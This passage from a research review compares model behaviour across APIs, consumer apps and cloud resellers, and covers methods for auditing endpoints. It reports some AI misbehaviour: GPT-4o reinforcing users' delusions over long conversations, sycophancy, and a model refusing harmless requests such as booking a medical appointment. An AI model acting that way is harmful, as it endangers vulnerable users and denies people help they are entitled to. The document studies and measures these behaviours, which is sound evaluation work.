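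Other settings had little effect. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting never changed accuracy significantly, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight trials. The researchers tried these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already small, so the trials provide little evidence about the sycophancy gap.

It is also unclear whether the app runs used a new chat for every question. They did according to the study's main description, but an appendix describes the bias questions as following one another in a single session. This probably didn't matter, because a repeat with separate requests gave nearly the same app scores for the two systems tested (83.1% instead of 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5).

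### Conversations about delusions

Most benchmark prompts get a single reply, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied longer conversations, in which a chatbot may gradually strengthen a user's false beliefs. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was showing signs of mania, exploring a conspiracy theory or developing a pseudo-scientific idea. Each of 14 opening messages started four conversations, one with each model through the API and one with each in the ChatGPT app. Research assistants pasted the messages into the app by hand.

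Two assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as suggesting outside help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. If $s_{c,t}$ is the total strength in turn $t$ of conversation $c$, the score is the average per reply:

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{14\times 20}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{20}s_{c,t}.$$

A reply with two moderate instances and one strong one thus counts as 7. The averages were as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

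| Model and surface | All negative | Reinforcing delusions | All positive | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 6.59 (0.84) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 3.57 (0.71) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 1.02 (0.40) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.06 (0.25) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

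GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. Its negative score differed by 5.3, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with slightly more negative and fewer positive behaviours in the app, but the evidence is weak. The difference was less than half a standard error for negative behaviour and about 1.8 standard errors for positive behaviour.

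GPT-4o's behavior in the API and the app differed most at the start of a conversation. After turn 15, it reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to about the same degree in both. A test that stopped after a few turns would have made the app look safer than it was in a long conversation. One assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app recommended professional help early on, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh turn.

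The grading was rather subjective, and the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. Whoever pasted the messages knew which system was replying. However, GPT-5 also graded the conversations, and its grades showed the same overall pattern.

Kirgis and colleagues sent their API requests through OpenRouter, so the API results reflect any changes the router made to those requests. ChatGPT also passes some sensitive messages to another model, which could matter more because many of the test conversations were the kind that would trigger this. In the app, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. Either a switch to a more careful model during emotional conversations or a system prompt with instructions about distress could produce that pattern.

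The API results also changed over time. SpiralBench, the benchmark that the researchers adapted, had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025. On the same 14 opening messages, it found roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a wide margin. These figures rely on GPT-5's grades alone, but GPT-4o's API scores stayed about the same between the two dates, so a change in the test procedure is a less likely cause. The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, refers to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name.

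### Moderation of sensitive statements

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, through both the API and the consumer app. They covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and other topics such as drugs and violence. The paper concludes that the apps moderate more heavily, meaning they withhold or soften more. How much more depends on the judge. The table counts the statements on which each judge found the app or the API stricter.

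| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

For ChatGPT, the ratio is 1.4 to 1 when GPT-4o is the judge and 15.6 to 1 when Claude is. Only Claude's counts differ by clearly more than chance would produce. If the API and the app were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight. The human annotators, who were two of the researchers, saw almost no difference, and their verdicts on ChatGPT matched Claude's for only 14% of statements.

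Results from a fourth judge, a classifier that labels each answer separately, contradict the overall conclusion for Gemini. It marked 89% of the API's answers and 78% of the app's as moderated. For ChatGPT, it marked 26% of the API's answers and 86% of the app's.

Some of the disagreement arises because the judges often differed on whether an informative answer with a warning counts as moderated. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the app as through the API, which leaves more room for warnings. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's answers were longer through the API and Claude still judged the Gemini app stricter.

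The experiment has other weaknesses. Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one answer per statement on each surface, so they couldn't separate a lasting difference from variation between runs. They put the same short instruction before each statement, but as a system prompt in the API and as part of the user's message in the app. They also included no harmless statements, which would have shown whether the apps were more cautious about everything.

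### Web search can reverse the gap

To separate the effect of the app from the effect of web search, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and in ChatGPT without logging in, each with and without search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, they used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench (a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge) and asked each one three times in every condition.

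| Accuracy | API, no search | App, no search | API, search | App, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy on both surfaces. On SafetyBench, it hurt the API so much more that the app went from 2.6 points behind to 3.8 points ahead. The size of this interaction is

$$(84.4-80.6)-(85.9-88.5)=6.4\text{ points}.$$

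On BBQ, the same calculation gives only 0.9 points. The gaps between surfaces were statistically significant in both directions on SafetyBench but not on BBQ.

The repeated runs also show how much disagreement is ordinary noise. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs gave different answers to 4.3% of questions and two app runs to 8.2%. An API run and an app run differed on 10.3%. In all four comparisons, answers differed more between the API and the app than between two runs of either one, though most of the disagreement would have occurred without switching between them.

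The form of the answers differed more than their accuracy. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench answers gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the app's. A study of how a model explains or justifies its answers could therefore get very different material from the API and the app, even where accuracy is similar. Only six of the 4,812 responses were refusals, which is too few to compare.

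### Different sources for the same question

The API and the consumer app differ more in the sources they cite than in their benchmark scores. In Encarnación and colleagues' experiment, only 4% of the cited web pages appeared in both for the same question. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, because repeating a search in just one of them can also return different pages.

The difference can follow a pattern that matters to the research question. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared the sources that ChatGPT's web interface and API recommended for German-language news. According to The Decoder, the researchers, at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks.

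| Share of cited sources | Web interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| welt.de and bild.de (Axel Springer) | about 13% | 2% |
| Public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

The newspaper site welt.de was the most cited source in ChatGPT's web interface but ranked 61st through the API, where encyclopedias such as Wikipedia supplied almost 15% of citations. Its publisher, Axel Springer, has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. A study that used only the API would have found little sign that ChatGPT favours Axel Springer's outlets. The agreement may not explain why they did well in the web interface, because that interface also favoured popular outlets in general.

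Two audits from September 2026 suggest that the pattern varies by company. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found that the app and the API cited no sites in common in 60.9% of ChatGPT comparisons and 43.4% of Gemini comparisons. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers' sites more often than its app did, while Gemini's API cited forums and social media more often than its app did.

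The second audit, *Sources of Truth* (2026), covers questions about mental health. On the English-language questions, the Gemini app cited 468 different sites and its API model cited 457. ChatGPT cited 641, while gpt-5.4-mini, the model tested through the API, cited 21. That small model may not be the one behind the app, so ChatGPT's gap could come from the product, the model or both.

### Neither surface is always safer

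The studies that measured safety-related behaviour don't agree on a direction, even for the same model.

| Behaviour | Model | Surface with the better result |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | Six of seven systems | API |
| Resisting sycophancy | GPT-5.3 Instant | App, by 3 points (may be chance) |
| Not encouraging delusions | GPT-4o | App |
| Not encouraging delusions | GPT-5 | No clear difference |
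| Social bias questions | GPT-5.3 Instant | App in one study, API in another |
| Safety knowledge, no search | GPT-5.3 Instant | API |
| Safety knowledge, with search | GPT-5.3 Instant | App |

The two studies disagree about social bias, even though both used BBQ and the same API name, gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Wang and colleagues found the app 2.5 points better than the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found it 2.8 points worse. Wang's group used paid business accounts, Encarnación's used no account, and the two groups drew different questions from the benchmark. Only Wang's result is statistically significant, so Encarnación's may be noise. But the type of account could also matter, in which case there is no single "ChatGPT" score to compare with the API.

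The table omits the moderation study because stricter moderation doesn't necessarily make an answer safer. For example, an app that adds a warning to its answer to a history question is moderating more strictly, but the warning doesn't prevent any harm.

### Did the app and the API run the same model?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the two surfaces may use different weights. Let $f(w,s)$ be the score of weights $w$ inside software $s$. The measured gap then has two parts:

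$$
\begin{aligned}
f(w_{\text{app}},s_{\text{app}})-f(w_{\text{API}},s_{\text{API}})={}&\underbrace{f(w_{\text{app}},s_{\text{app}})-f(w_{\text{API}},s_{\text{app}})}_{\text{different weights}}\\
&+\underbrace{f(w_{\text{API}},s_{\text{app}})-f(w_{\text{API}},s_{\text{API}})}_{\text{different software}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

To separate the two parts, someone would have to run the API's weights inside the app's software, and only the developer can do that.

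Researchers instead match models by name, and some matches are better than others. For GPT-5.3 Instant, Wang and colleagues had an API endpoint that, like gpt-5-chat-latest, follows the version in ChatGPT, but for GPT-5.4 Thinking they had to use a version with a fixed date. The average gap between the app and the API was smaller for GPT-5.3 Instant (2.4 points) than for GPT-5.4 Thinking (4.6 points), but GPT-5.3 Instant still scored 8.7 points lower in the app on TruthfulQA and 7.4 points lower on WinoGrande. Even a well-matched name doesn't guarantee identical weights, since a company could, for example, quantize the model differently for the app and the API.

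Even if the objection is right, an API score is a poor substitute for a test of the app. The researchers recorded more sycophantic answers from Haiku 4.5 in the Claude app than through the API, and the app's users get those answers whether different weights or different instructions cause them. The changes in ranking also hold whatever the cause, except where the systems' scores were too close to rank reliably.

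Comparisons within one surface don't depend on whether it matches another surface either. An approximate system prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score on the sycophancy test by 30 points through the API alone, which is good evidence that instructions can change this behaviour a great deal. Web search lowered the API's SafetyBench score by 7.9 points. GPT-5's behaviour also reversed within the API between August and October 2025, and a change of weights is one of the most likely explanations.

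The evidence for what causes these differences is weaker. The 3.4-point gap doesn't show that the app's extra layers make a model less accurate, and GPT-4o's better behaviour in the app doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards there worked. Lipphardt and colleagues infer that Google and OpenAI apply different moderation policies to their apps and APIs. They may be right, but two versions of a model under one policy could also give different answers, and the researchers' judges didn't agree on how different the answers were.

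## What changes when a closed model is reached through a cloud reseller?

A cloud reseller may add its own content filter, rename the model, leave out some features and run it on the reseller's own hardware and software. The filter alone can change a measured refusal rate by tens of percentage points, depending on how the researcher counts blocked requests. It is much less clear whether the model itself answers differently.

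The three main resellers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's platform is Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Amazon's is Bedrock, and Google's is Agent Platform, which includes what used to be Vertex AI.

### Who runs the model?

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, either that company or the model's developer may run it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways to get Claude from Amazon. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, while Amazon handles logins and billing. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. Google Cloud also has one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

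Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry, whether the machines are Azure's or its own. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers choose between the two in the "Model version" menu, and the default settings select Azure if both are available. Two researchers who deploy Claude Opus 5.5 on Foundry could therefore use different infrastructure without noticing.

The table shows how the name of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, varies between platforms.

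| Route | Who runs the model | Name in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The same |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | claude-sonnet-4-5@20250929 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5, or any name the customer chooses |

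A log from Foundry may contain only a name such as "my-claude-deployment", which identifies neither the model nor its version. In the Bedrock name, "us" means that Amazon keeps the request in the United States, while "global" means that Amazon can send it to any region with spare capacity. Google's customers can tie a model to a single region only if it is Claude Sonnet 4.6 or earlier, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

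Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so a model may disappear from one platform while another still offers it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has a different name on each of Bedrock's two endpoints, according to *OpenAI models* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. When GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came to Bedrock in June 2026, Amazon announced that they ran on Bedrock's own inference engine. Changing the engine shifted some open-weight models' scores in Pape and colleagues' tests. It could also change the results of OpenAI's models, but Amazon's announcement includes no comparison of Bedrock with OpenAI's API.

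### Missing and late features

Claude on Bedrock has no built-in web search, web page retrieval or code execution. Google's version has no built-in page retrieval or code execution. Deployments on Azure's machines also have no built-in code execution and offer only the basic versions of web search and page retrieval. A researcher can supply a substitute tool, but the experiment then tests Claude with a different search engine or programming environment.

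Features can also arrive late. Virtualization Review's *As with VS Code, Microsoft Foundry Meets Claude on Its Own Terms* (2026) reports that Claude became generally available on Foundry in June 2026, but Microsoft didn't announce web search and four other features for Azure-hosted deployments until August. New features usually reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's API, while Amazon sets the schedule for Bedrock.

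Some of these differences are easy to notice. Requesting an unsupported feature on an Azure-hosted deployment returns an error, so the researcher knows the test didn't run as planned. Documentation can be more misleading. For example, OpenAI warns that its own API guide may describe features that don't exist on Bedrock.

### The platforms' own filters

By default, Microsoft uses classifiers to check prompts to OpenAI's models, and the models' answers, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifiers rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high, and the default setting blocks anything rated medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Detectors for jailbreak attempts, known text such as song lyrics, and public code are also on by default.

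Microsoft's published definitions of the medium level include historical references to genocide that don't endorse it, so the default filter could block an ordinary history question. But none of the four categories is specifically about fraud or hacking, so requests for help with those may get through.

Any customer can tighten these filters, or loosen them until they block only high-severity content. Turning them off, or making them label content without blocking it, requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft isn't accepting new ones, so most researchers can't remove the filters.

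The names of the filter settings are confusing. "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, but Microsoft calls it the least restrictive in one guide. Without further detail, "filter set to low" in a paper could mean either the strictest or the least restrictive setting.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains how to tell when the filter has blocked something or failed to run. A blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error. If the filter blocks an answer, the request succeeds, but the response gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping and usually contains no text. With streaming, the researcher may already have received part of the answer before the block. If the filter fails or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message inside the response.

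Microsoft filters GPT on Foundry by default, but it tells customers that the platform has no built-in content filtering for Claude, although they can add their own. A researcher who compares the two models there with the default settings is therefore comparing one behind Microsoft's filter with one that isn't. Anthropic's own safety systems still check Claude requests on Foundry.

On Bedrock, a customer has to create a "guardrail" to use Amazon's optional filters. The filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a scale based on the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the content. A mild insult that the classifier identifies with high confidence could therefore rank above a dangerous but ambiguous request.

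Google is both Gemini's developer and the cloud company that offers it. For the developer API, Google's *Safety settings* lists the adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content as off by default. It lists protections against core harms, such as danger to children, as always on.

| Platform and model | Default filter | Scale | Loosest setting for most customers | Sign of a block |
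|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, OpenAI's models | On, from medium severity | Severity | High severity only | Error for a prompt, "content_filter" for an answer |
| Foundry, Claude | None from Microsoft | – | – | Depends on any filter the customer adds |
| Bedrock | None until the customer creates a guardrail | Confidence | No guardrail | A message the customer writes |
| Google's developer API, Gemini | Core protections only | Probability of harm | Core protections only | A block reason or finish reason |

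Bedrock's guardrail messages are the easiest to mistake for something the model wrote. *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, a guide from the business software company Infor, shows the response to a blocked Claude request. The field that normally holds Claude's answer contains "Blocked due to policy violation." The response names Claude as the model but records zero input and output tokens. A script that saves only the answer field would record this refusal as Claude's.

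Customers can also mistake a refusal by the model for a block by the reseller's filter. In an April 2026 forum post, Mujtaba (2026), *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a customer complained that a model kept declining harmless requests, such as booking a medical appointment, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest. Azure normally marks a block with an error or a special stopping reason, so an apology in ordinary text may well come from the model. We can't determine the cause from one forum post, but if the model was refusing, loosening the filters wouldn't fix it.

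Anthropic's own classifiers can probably refuse Claude requests on these platforms too. After such a refusal, the API can automatically fall back to another Claude model. The three resellers' own Claude services don't support this, and Anthropic tells the resellers' customers to build the fallback into their own programs.

### How should blocked requests count?

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 harmful prompts to an endpoint with a filter. The filter stops 500 of them before they reach the model. Of the other 500, the model refuses 350 and complies with 150. The refusal rate depends on how the researcher counts the 500 blocked prompts.

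| Treatment of blocks | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as refusals | (500 + 350) / 1,000 | 85% | How often does the whole system withhold help? |
| Drop them | 350 / 500 | 70% | How often does the model refuse what this filter lets through? |
| Count them as non-refusals | 350 / 1,000 | 35% | For what share of all prompts does the model do the refusing? |

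The first figure shows how much help the public could get from this endpoint. The third helps separate the filter's effect from the model's, but a reader who takes it as the model's refusal rate will think the model is far more compliant than it is.

None of these figures shows how often the model would refuse if it received all 1,000 prompts. If $r$ is the share of the blocked prompts that it would have refused, that rate is

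$$R = 0.5\,r + 0.35.$$

Since $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1, $R$ lies between 35% and 85%. Dropping the blocked prompts gives the correct answer only if $r$ is 0.7, meaning the model would have refused the blocked prompts as often as the others.

There is little reason to expect that, because a filter doesn't block prompts at random. It may mostly block blatant requests, which the model would nearly always have refused. If $r = 0.98$, the model's true rate is 84%, and dropping the blocks understates it by 14 points. If the same model scored 84% on an unfiltered platform, a careless reader might conclude that the reseller had weakened its safety training. But a jailbreak detector may remove the prompts that the model is least likely to refuse. If $r = 0.2$, the true rate is 45%, and dropping the blocks overstates it by 25 points.

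The researcher can compare this endpoint with an unfiltered one using only the 500 prompts that reached the model on both. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to the kinds of prompts that the filter lets through.

If a filter blocks an answer, the model has already written something that the filter flagged as harmful, so the model has probably complied with the request. Counting the answer as a refusal would then record compliance as refusal. Some blocked answers may still be refusals that quoted the harmful request, so a researcher who can't see the text should report blocked answers as a separate group.

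### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A model can be at least as reliable through a reseller as through its developer's own API. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse, mostly on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company was serving Claude through its API, Bedrock and Vertex AI, on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

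| Fault | Models affected | Anthropic's API | Bedrock | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% | Less than 0.0004% |
| TPU servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Affected, share not published | Not affected | Not affected |
| TPU servers chose tokens wrongly | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Affected, share not published | Not affected | Not affected |

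The first fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers, and the worst hour came on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so the fault affected some users much more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

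The second fault came from a wrong setting on TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code.

The third fault affected how the software chose each token. To save time, the software searched for a small set of the most probable tokens and picked from it. New code for this step exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates code for TPUs, and the search sometimes returned the wrong set. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

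Google makes TPUs, but neither TPU fault affected customers of Google's cloud. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell from a cloud company's name which hardware faults might affect an experiment.

Repairs also reached the platforms at different times. According to a timeline by FAUN.dev, a news site for software developers, the routing code was repaired on 4 September, but the repair was not complete on Vertex AI until 16 September and on Bedrock until 18 September. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September. A researcher who waited for that notice before using Bedrock could still have encountered the fault, though very rarely.

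Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token didn't always lead to a wrong answer. Anthropic also admitted it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The symptoms differed between platforms and models, as The Decoder also reported.

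An average score could easily hide the routing fault. If requests on the wrong servers scored 10 points lower, the average would fall by 0.08 points at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. Both drops are smaller than the standard error of a 500-question test with a score of about 80%, which is 1.8 points. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

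### Do the answers differ between platforms?

None of the evidence reviewed here includes a controlled estimate of how much a closed model's accuracy or refusal rate changes when a researcher moves from the developer's API to a reseller. Anthropic published how many requests the routing fault affected, but not how far scores fell on each platform. The platform guides from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI describe settings and features but don't give test results for the same model on two platforms. The studies by Wang, Baumann and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues compared APIs with consumer apps, not with resellers.

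An early test by Proof News, a US investigative news outlet, has the same limitation. In 2024, one of its journalists asked Claude whether climate change was a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while in the consumer app it firmly rejected the idea. The journalist then tried a question from Anthropic's library of sample prompts, about a reporter who has been offered a bribe to bury a story. The API version at first declined to give advice, but after Anthropic updated it, it recommended refusing the bribe.

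The test drew attention to a real problem, since Anthropic had told Proof News that its chatbot's election safeguards didn't extend to the API. But the article gives no model versions and reports only a few answers, so the climate answers could differ because of chance, the app's instructions or different versions of Claude.

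## How can a researcher test what an endpoint is serving?

A researcher can collect answers from an endpoint and from a trusted reference, then calculate whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Some of these tests cost less than a dollar. The tests can show that an endpoint behaves differently from the reference, but they rarely reveal the cause. The most sensitive ones can distinguish between most hosts of the same model.

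### Choosing a reference

| Reference | Usable for | What a mismatch shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own run of the published weights | Open-weight models | The endpoint behaves differently from these weights on the researcher's stack | Which of the two stacks has the fault |
| First-party endpoint | Any model the developer serves | The host behaves differently from the developer's service | Whether the developer's service adds something to the weights |
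| Earlier sample from the same endpoint | Any model | Something has changed | Whether the endpoint was right in the first place |

A mistake in the researcher's own run can make every host look wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared hosts of Llama models with Meta's published weights. The standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date, but the prompt lengths that the hosts reported fit the older Llama 3 template instead. The researchers therefore used the older template for their own run.

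Moonshot's verifiers use the company's own API as their reference, but a first-party endpoint may have features that other hosts lack. For example, an honest host that runs Kimi K2 without the constrained decoding in Moonshot's API could fail to match the reference.

A mismatch between a host's output and a researcher's own run doesn't prove that the host is dishonest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several hosts of two small models. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched the researchers' own runs, but rounding and different engines would produce such mismatches.

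A large accuracy gap can appear even when an endpoint is serving the right model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found that a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored about 18% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57% for the 16-bit original. The same 4-bit version lost much less accuracy in a spot check on another engine, so the researchers suspected a bug in vLLM, the engine they had used for the benchmarks.

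### Model Equality Testing

Because exact matches are too much to expect, Gao and colleagues compare the whole range of answers that two endpoints give. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the maximum answer length and the sampling settings. In their main experiments, the model had to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1.
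2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, or 250 from each.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Calculate how much more alike the answers are within each set than between the two sets.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

The count in step 3 is called a Hamming kernel. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ with a maximum length of $L$, it is

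$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y'_i],$$

where each term is 1 if the answers match at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. Step 4 uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If $P$ is the reference's distribution of answers to a prompt and $Q$ the endpoint's, the distance is

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

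averaged over the prompts.

Suppose each answer is a single word. The reference returns "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the endpoint returns each 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5 as well. The distance is $0.68+0.5-2\times0.5=0.18$. If the endpoint also returned "red" 80% of the time, the distance would be zero.

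Finally, the researcher can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original. If 4 of 1,000 splits reach it, the p-value is 0.004. A researcher who runs the weights can instead draw many pairs of samples from the reference and see how far apart the two samples in a pair usually are.

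Because the kernel compares each position separately, it misses some differences. A reference that produces "AA" or "BB" equally often and an endpoint that produces "AB" or "BA" equally often would have a distance of zero. The test's sensitivity also depends heavily on the model, which is a bigger problem in practice. The table shows how often the test detected quantization in simulations with 250 answers from each side, and how often it raised a false alarm.

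| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

Passing the test would therefore be good evidence that an endpoint isn't serving a quantized Llama 3 70B, but very weak evidence for Gemma 2 9B. The test also detected fine-tuning and incorrect temperature settings, and it almost always detected a model from a different family.

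### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights at both 32 and 16 bits and flagged it only if it differed from both, so a host wouldn't fail for using ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required an endpoint to fail at least half of the tests before flagging it.

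The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale had no flagged endpoints. The Wikipedia test cost $0.14 for the most expensive endpoint, and a test with longer answers cost $0.93.

The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They were also less varied. Asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, Perplexity's model named St. Martin's Press as the publisher in all three published samples, while the reference named it in one. A lower temperature than the researchers requested could produce this pattern, so the large difference doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

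Together passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect the answers, in its case quantization. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together. They did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

These results are out of date because the models are old, Anyscale closed its endpoints during the audit, and hosts often change their software. The test is still in use, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

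### Why paired scores help

Model Equality Testing can detect a difference that has no effect on a study's results. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. A researcher who mainly cares about accuracy can give both endpoints the same questions and compare the results question by question.

Suppose two hosts answer 500 questions. Host A gets 80% right and host B 76%, as follows:

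| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 360 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 80 |

A test that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence of a difference. But the scores aren't independent, because a question that is hard on host A is usually hard on host B too. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions on which the hosts disagree. If $b$ is the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, then

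$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20}=\frac{400}{60}=6.67,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The data are the same, but pairing has removed the variation in the questions' difficulty.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon adapted this test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse. If it hasn't, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. In the example, the chance of 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is about 0.7%. This one-sided test should be used only if the researcher decided in advance to test whether host B is worse.

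They tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the run, or changing the engine, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs, changed the correctness of 1.3% to 2.8% of answers, and the test rightly flagged none of these changes. It did flag an 8-bit KV cache, which lowered accuracy by only 0.79 points ($p=0.00002$). The paired standard error was 0.19 points. Treating the scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points, too large to detect the drop reliably.

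The number of changed answers doesn't reliably show whether a model got worse. With 8-bit weights and activations, 8.7% of answers changed correctness and accuracy stayed the same. With the 8-bit cache, almost the same share changed (9.0%), but more of them became wrong.

McNemar's test misses changes that cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) includes an extreme case in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.9% on 198 geography questions both before and after quantization. Thirty-four answers had become right and 34 had become wrong, so the p-value was 1.0 even though about a third of the results had changed. A researcher who studies individual answers should therefore report $b$ and $c$ as well as the p-value.

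The test also needs enough questions. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

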